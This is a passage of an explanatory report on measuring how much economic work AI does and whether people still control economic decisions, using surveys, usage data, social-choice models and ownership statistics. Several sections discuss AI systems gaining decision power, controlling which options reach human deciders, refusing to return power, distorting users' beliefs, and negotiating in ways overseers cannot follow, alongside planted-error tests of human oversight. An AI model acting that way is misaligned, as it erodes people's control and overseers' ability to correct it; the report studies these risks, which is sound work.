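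Furman's estimate uses the Federal Reserve's model, in which interest rates can rise in response to the boom and hold back housing and other investment. The headline figure is a simple sum of contributions, which ignores such effects. Furman's estimate also leaves out any productivity gains from AI.

Some estimates inflate AI's role by using a category that is too broad. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) reports that investment in information technology added 7.6 percentage points to the growth of private fixed investment in the first quarter of 2025. Total growth was 7.1%, so the rest of private fixed investment shrank overall. But the information technology category includes all business computers and software, from payroll systems to laptops. Subtracting imported hardware, on the other hand, can understate AI's role, because American companies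 design many of the chips that Asian factories make, and their income from this is part of US GDP.

Rising share prices have added about as much to GDP as the construction boom, because shareholders who feel richer spend more. Including this spending doubles Furman's estimate of the boost to GDP, to 0.6%. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's launch. These gains have made AI's owners much wealthier, but no measure of GDP counts them as income.

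### How much of the work does AI do?

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts the results up to October 2026. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 40.7% had used AI in the previous two weeks, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. A year earlier the figures ranged from 7% to 13%, depending on firm size, but most of the increase may be due to a change in the survey question. The Bureau used to ask whether firms used AI to produce goods or services. In November 2025 it began asking whether they used it in any business function, so the older figures are not comparable.

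Surveys like this count a law firm where one partner tried a chatbot the same as a firm where AI drafts every contract. The rapid growth in adoption that Carollo and colleagues report is therefore weak evidence of how much work AI does.

Hours of AI-assisted work would be more informative. If 40% of workers used AI for 15% of their time, AI would assist with 6% of all hours. But in an assisted hour, AI might have written nearly everything or only corrected punctuation. Hours also leave out the tasks that AI does without workers, which matter most here. In the 100-task example, nobody works on the 50 tasks that AI took over, so a survey of workers would find no AI-assisted hours.

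Another approach is to test what AI can do. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

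The index measures AI's capability, not its deployment. AI may do less than 41% of freelance work because clients may not know what it can do, may not trust it, or may need someone to take responsibility for the result. The index also covers only projects that a person can complete on a computer and send to a client, so the figure doesn't apply to all work. Its advantage over usage counts is that each project had a price for human work. A usage count would make an AI system that writes a thousand summaries nobody reads look very productive.

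AI companies hold much of the missing information about deployment. Brookings has published a proposal for a Generative AI Intensity Index, which would combine official surveys with usage data from AI providers to show adoption by industry and region. To calculate AI's share of work from the index, statisticians would still have to decide which uses replaced work a person would have done, and what that person would have been paid.

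## Can any indicator show whether people still control economic decisions?

Knowing exactly what share of work AI does would not show who controls that work. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* raises this objection to many proposed indicators. If everyone uses AI to write code, programmers have not necessarily lost anything important, and many people would welcome the extra output. A programmer who finishes a month's plans in a week may have more say over the product than before, while another may release code that nobody on the team can explain, but an adoption survey would count both simply as AI users.

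Mathematical definitions of empowerment don't remove the difficulty. The post mentions one called POWER, from research on AI agents. It measures roughly how well an agent could achieve its goals from its present position, averaged over many possible goals. The calculation assumes that the agent always takes the best available action. Someone holding a remote control for the whole universe, with unlabeled buttons, would therefore score very high but still be unable to get what they want.

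### Testing the people who use AI

The post suggests checking whether people can predict what a system will do. A tool empowers an artist if it can produce the particular picture they have in mind, while prompting an image generator is more like choosing among pictures that someone else made. A company could run a similar test by asking its purchasing manager to predict which supplier the AI will choose. But prediction is an imperfect measure of control, since people hire lawyers for advice they can't predict, and a commuter who has memorized the timetable doesn't control the trains. If a manager used to predict well, a decline over several years would be stronger evidence of lost control than a single low score.

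Another option is to ask people whether they feel in control, but the evidence so far suggests caution. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for their potential to give users false beliefs, value judgments that were not really their own, or reasons to act in ways that didn't fit their values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average.

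A thumbs-up doesn't measure control, and most of the worrying conversations were about matters such as relationships and health. Still, some users later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, and one wrote "it wasn't me". Researchers should probably survey people again after they have lived with the results.

The post's most practical idea is to plant errors. An employer slips bad recommendations into the stream that a human overseer approves, and counts how many the overseer catches. This would settle a question that records of overridden recommendations cannot. Take two loan officers (the figures are invented) who never reject a correct recommendation:

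| | AI recommendations that are wrong | Errors the officer catches | Recommendations overridden | Planted errors caught, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful officer, accurate AI | 2% | 90% | 1.8% | 45 |
| Inattentive officer, worse AI | 10% | 18% | 1.8% | 9 |

Both officers override 1.8% of recommendations, but only one of them is supervising the AI.

A commenter on the post points out that planted errors mostly test for failures that somebody expected. Such tests also miss failures in the overseer's institution. Staff may spot a problem but keep quiet because admitting it creates legal liability, or they may report it and wait months for a response. A better test would follow each planted error until someone stopped the loan.

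### Counting who can settle a decision

These tests examine one person at a time, but boards, committees and legislatures make many of the largest economic decisions. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, RAND researchers Moon and Boudreaux (2026) describe such groups with social choice theory, the mathematics of combining individual preferences into a group decision. They start from the decisive coalition, a set of members whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive.

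Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also name three ways in which AI can reduce human agency:

- Human disenfranchisement: fewer people take part in decisions.
- AI enfranchisement: AI systems gain decision-making power themselves.
- AI agenda control: AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

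An invented investment committee shows how the metrics work. It has five members and decides by majority, so any three can settle a vote, and there are ten possible groups of three. If AI systems replace members one at a time, the ten groups change as follows:

| AI members | Groups of people only | Mixed groups | Groups of AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
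| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If AI systems replace people on a five-member committee that decides by majority vote, any three members can still win, so there are always ten minimal winning coalitions. With two AI members, every winning coalition still includes a person. With three, one of the ten minimal coalitions is all AI, and people can no longer win a vote on their own. The number and size of the minimal coalitions stay the same, so the change is visible only in which members they contain. If two people instead left and nobody replaced them, any two of the remaining three members could decide, and there would be three minimal coalitions of two members instead of ten of three.

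In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A business whose founder decides everything has the same structure, so the structure alone doesn't mean AI is in charge. Boudreaux's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026) gives several reasons why people might not recover their position when the coalition consists of AI systems. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated.

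Formal membership can badly understate AI's influence. Suppose the committee's two AI members run on the same model and always vote together. If the three people vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way, the AI side wins seven votes in eight, and each person's side wins five in eight. If one of the three people always follows the AI members' advice, the AI side wins every time, even though the table would still show a person in every winning group.

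The British monarch is an older example. No bill becomes law without royal assent, so the monarch belongs to every coalition that can pass one. No monarch has refused assent since 1708.

Agenda control is similarly easy to miss. If software screens 200 companies and shows the committee only three, its five human members can debate those three freely and never learn what the other 197 were. Applying the model properly would mean counting the screening as a separate decision in which no person took part. Boudreaux also suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision a single system handles. In June 2026 RAND was developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models might affect human decision-making.

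### What usage data show in 2026

"Gradual Disempowerment" called for measuring the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI primarily makes. This requires a list of major decisions and a record of who made each one. Asking only who signed would nearly always produce a person's name, so a survey could also ask directors who proposed the options for their last five large investments, who recommended one, and whether anyone seriously considered rejecting the recommendation.

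Anthropic's study of its own staff offers some evidence of what happens when a company delegates heavily to AI. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half the work week to read everything their agents produced. If that output quadrupled and they read no faster, they could read only half of it by reading full-time.

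*An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic come from agents waiting for human input. The delays could be a sign that oversight is working, but they also give the company a reason to let agents ask less often. Wilmers and colleagues find that employees respond by building tools to monitor their agents, so employees increasingly see the work through summaries. Agent hours are also a poor measure of decisions, because an agent might run software tests all night without deciding anything important, while a manager might approve a budget in a minute. Anthropic is also an AI company and not a typical employer.

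The paper's other measure of control was the scale of AI spending that no person supervises. Anthropic's *Project Deal* is an example of what such spending might look like. Claude interviewed Anthropic employees about the items they wanted to trade, their asking prices and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. Each employee's agent then posted listings, made offers and closed deals with other agents, and the employees met afterward to swap the goods. Whether these trades were "unsupervised" depends on whether setting the terms in advance counts as supervision.

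The total value of payments made through AI agents would not show whether people still control economic decisions. It would combine purchases by a shopper who picks a pair of shoes and lets an agent pay with those by a company whose agent chooses the supplier, quantity and price. Standing orders and trading algorithms already move money without anyone approving each payment. The total would also count resales repeatedly, so if agents sold the same $100 item ten times, it would include $1,000 of payments. A more useful statistic would count only purchases where the agent chose what to buy, and would report separately how many of those a person reviewed in time to cancel.

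Usage logs offer far more data. The Anthropic Economic Index uses software to classify Claude conversations as augmentation, where the user learns, works through a task with Claude or gets feedback, or as automation, where the user hands over the task with little further input. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic found that augmentation made up just over half of conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer service, while automation made up most of the traffic from customers who connect their own software to Claude.

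The categories of automation and augmentation don't neatly match how much control people have. "Translate this document" counts as automation, although the text largely determines the answer. A request to edit an email followed by an instruction to make it more casual also counts as automation, even though the user is steering the result. A long conversation in which someone accepts every suggestion could count as augmentation.

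Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) comes closer to measuring control by rating how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Translations and calculations score lowest, while websites, games and presentations score high because they involve many choices. Conversations in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, score 0.37 points higher on average than those in its chat and Cowork products. About two thirds of that difference comes from people delegating more within the same kind of task. For example, a blog post typically takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but a single human prompt in Claude Code.

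The shift toward agents therefore seems to increase delegation, at least among Claude's users. But people apparently stay involved where the work is most valuable. In a work conversation on chat or Cowork, they take about 1.5 times as many turns when the task comes from the best-paid third of occupations as when it comes from the worst-paid third. However, the number of turns is a poor measure of whether anyone would notice a bad recommendation.

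Anthropic also linked a survey of about 9,700 users to up to 20 of each person's sessions from mid-May to early June. Those who used Claude in the most automated way were the most optimistic about what AI would do for their pay, job security and autonomy at work over the next year. They may be right, but people who are already enthusiastic about AI may also delegate more to it. Adjusting for how long people had used Claude, however, hardly changed the result. The sample is far from representative, since about 30% of respondents work in computing or mathematics and only 12% are women. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) notes that Anthropic has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary.

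### Who commands the resources

People can influence an economy without making its decisions, by spending money, owning companies and paying the taxes that governments need. Indicators of this influence are easier to build than indicators of who makes the decisions, because statistical offices and tax authorities already collect much of the data.

Household consumption's share of GDP is closely related to the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which firms serve people because people are their customers. The share is a little over two thirds in the US, and it would fall if AI companies spent most of their income on more computing power. But it is only about 40% in China, mainly because China saves and invests so much, so a low share doesn't by itself show that AI has displaced people as customers. The US figure also includes medical care that insurers and the government pay for,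 and it doesn't show how much of the spending comes from a few rich households.

Ownership determines what a low labor share means for most people. Imagine 100 households with a combined income of $10 million a year, of which wages are 10%. Each household earns $10,000 from work. In one version they own all the capital equally, and in the other a single household owns it:

| | Equal ownership | One owner |
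|---|---|---|
| Labor's share of income | 10% | 10% |
| Typical household's income | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Richest household's income | $100,000 | $9,010,000 |
| Share of all income going to the other 99 | 99% | 9.9% |

If labor's share were 60% and one owner held all the capital, the typical household would get $60,000. It would be better off if labor's share were 10% and households owned the capital equally.

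The United States is much closer to narrow ownership. The richest tenth of households own close to nine tenths of household-held stock, and the poorer half own about 1%. Traditional pensions spread the benefits somewhat more widely, but future pensioners rarely vote the shares. Owning shares in AI companies may not bring control either. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta with well under a fifth of its shares. An indicator of who owns AI should therefore record voting rights as well as income. The paper's proposal to compare wealth in AI-heavy and human-centric industries also would not show who owns or controls that wealth, because a rise in AI companies' value could belong to a few founders or to millions of future pensioners.

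Governments' dependence on workers can also be measured, by the share of their revenue that comes from taxes on labor. In fiscal year 2024, payroll taxes brought in about 35% of US federal revenue, individual income taxes 49% and corporate income taxes 11%. If two thirds of the income tax came from pay, labor supplied roughly two thirds of all federal revenue. The government therefore loses money when people lose their jobs, which gives it an incentive to keep them employed. That incentive would weaken if labor's share of revenue fell because AI profits had replaced wages. But the share would also fall if Congress cut payroll taxes and raised taxes on companies, which many workers would welcome. Anyone using this indicator would have to separate changes in tax law from changes in where income comes from.

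### What existing dashboards track

The most developed dashboard is Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which started in June. Each month, its employment section updates the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, using data from 25,000 firms that employed 4.6 million workers with known occupations in November 2022. Since then, young workers' employment has shrunk by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. The dashboard also compares these trends with Anthropic's data on automation and augmentation. Young people's employment has grown less, or fallen, in occupations where Claude's users automate more, but it has no clear relationship with augmentation. The distinction therefore seems to matter for jobs, although this correlation across occupations could have other causes.

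Another section tracks 12 signs of "transformation", meaning explosive growth driven by AI. In May 2026 Stanford rated the evidence as strong for two signs, mild for three and absent for seven, and found no decisive evidence overall. Capital's share of income received one of the two strong ratings because it has kept rising. But the rise began long before generative AI, so the rating is weak evidence that AI is responsible.

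The Stanford Digital Economy Lab organizes the project around five questions about jobs and wages, total output, benefits to consumers, hiring and skills, and how people use AI. The last, which covers how far AI complements or replaces human labor, is the closest to control, but none is about who makes decisions. The Anthropic dashboard shows whether people collaborate with Claude or delegate to it, by US state and for hundreds of occupations, but it covers only one company's products. *Tracking AI Influence* is explicitly about gradual disempowerment and aims to collect indicators of AI's influence across the economy, culture and social life. The objection about adoption figures also applies to these indicators, since AI can become more influential because people use it to get what they want.

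Usage data may also become harder to interpret. Anthropic expects that AI systems may increasingly deal with one another, perhaps in ways that neither people nor simple classifiers can follow. Even if an agent negotiating with another company's agent left a complete log, an overseer might be unable to tell from it who decided what.
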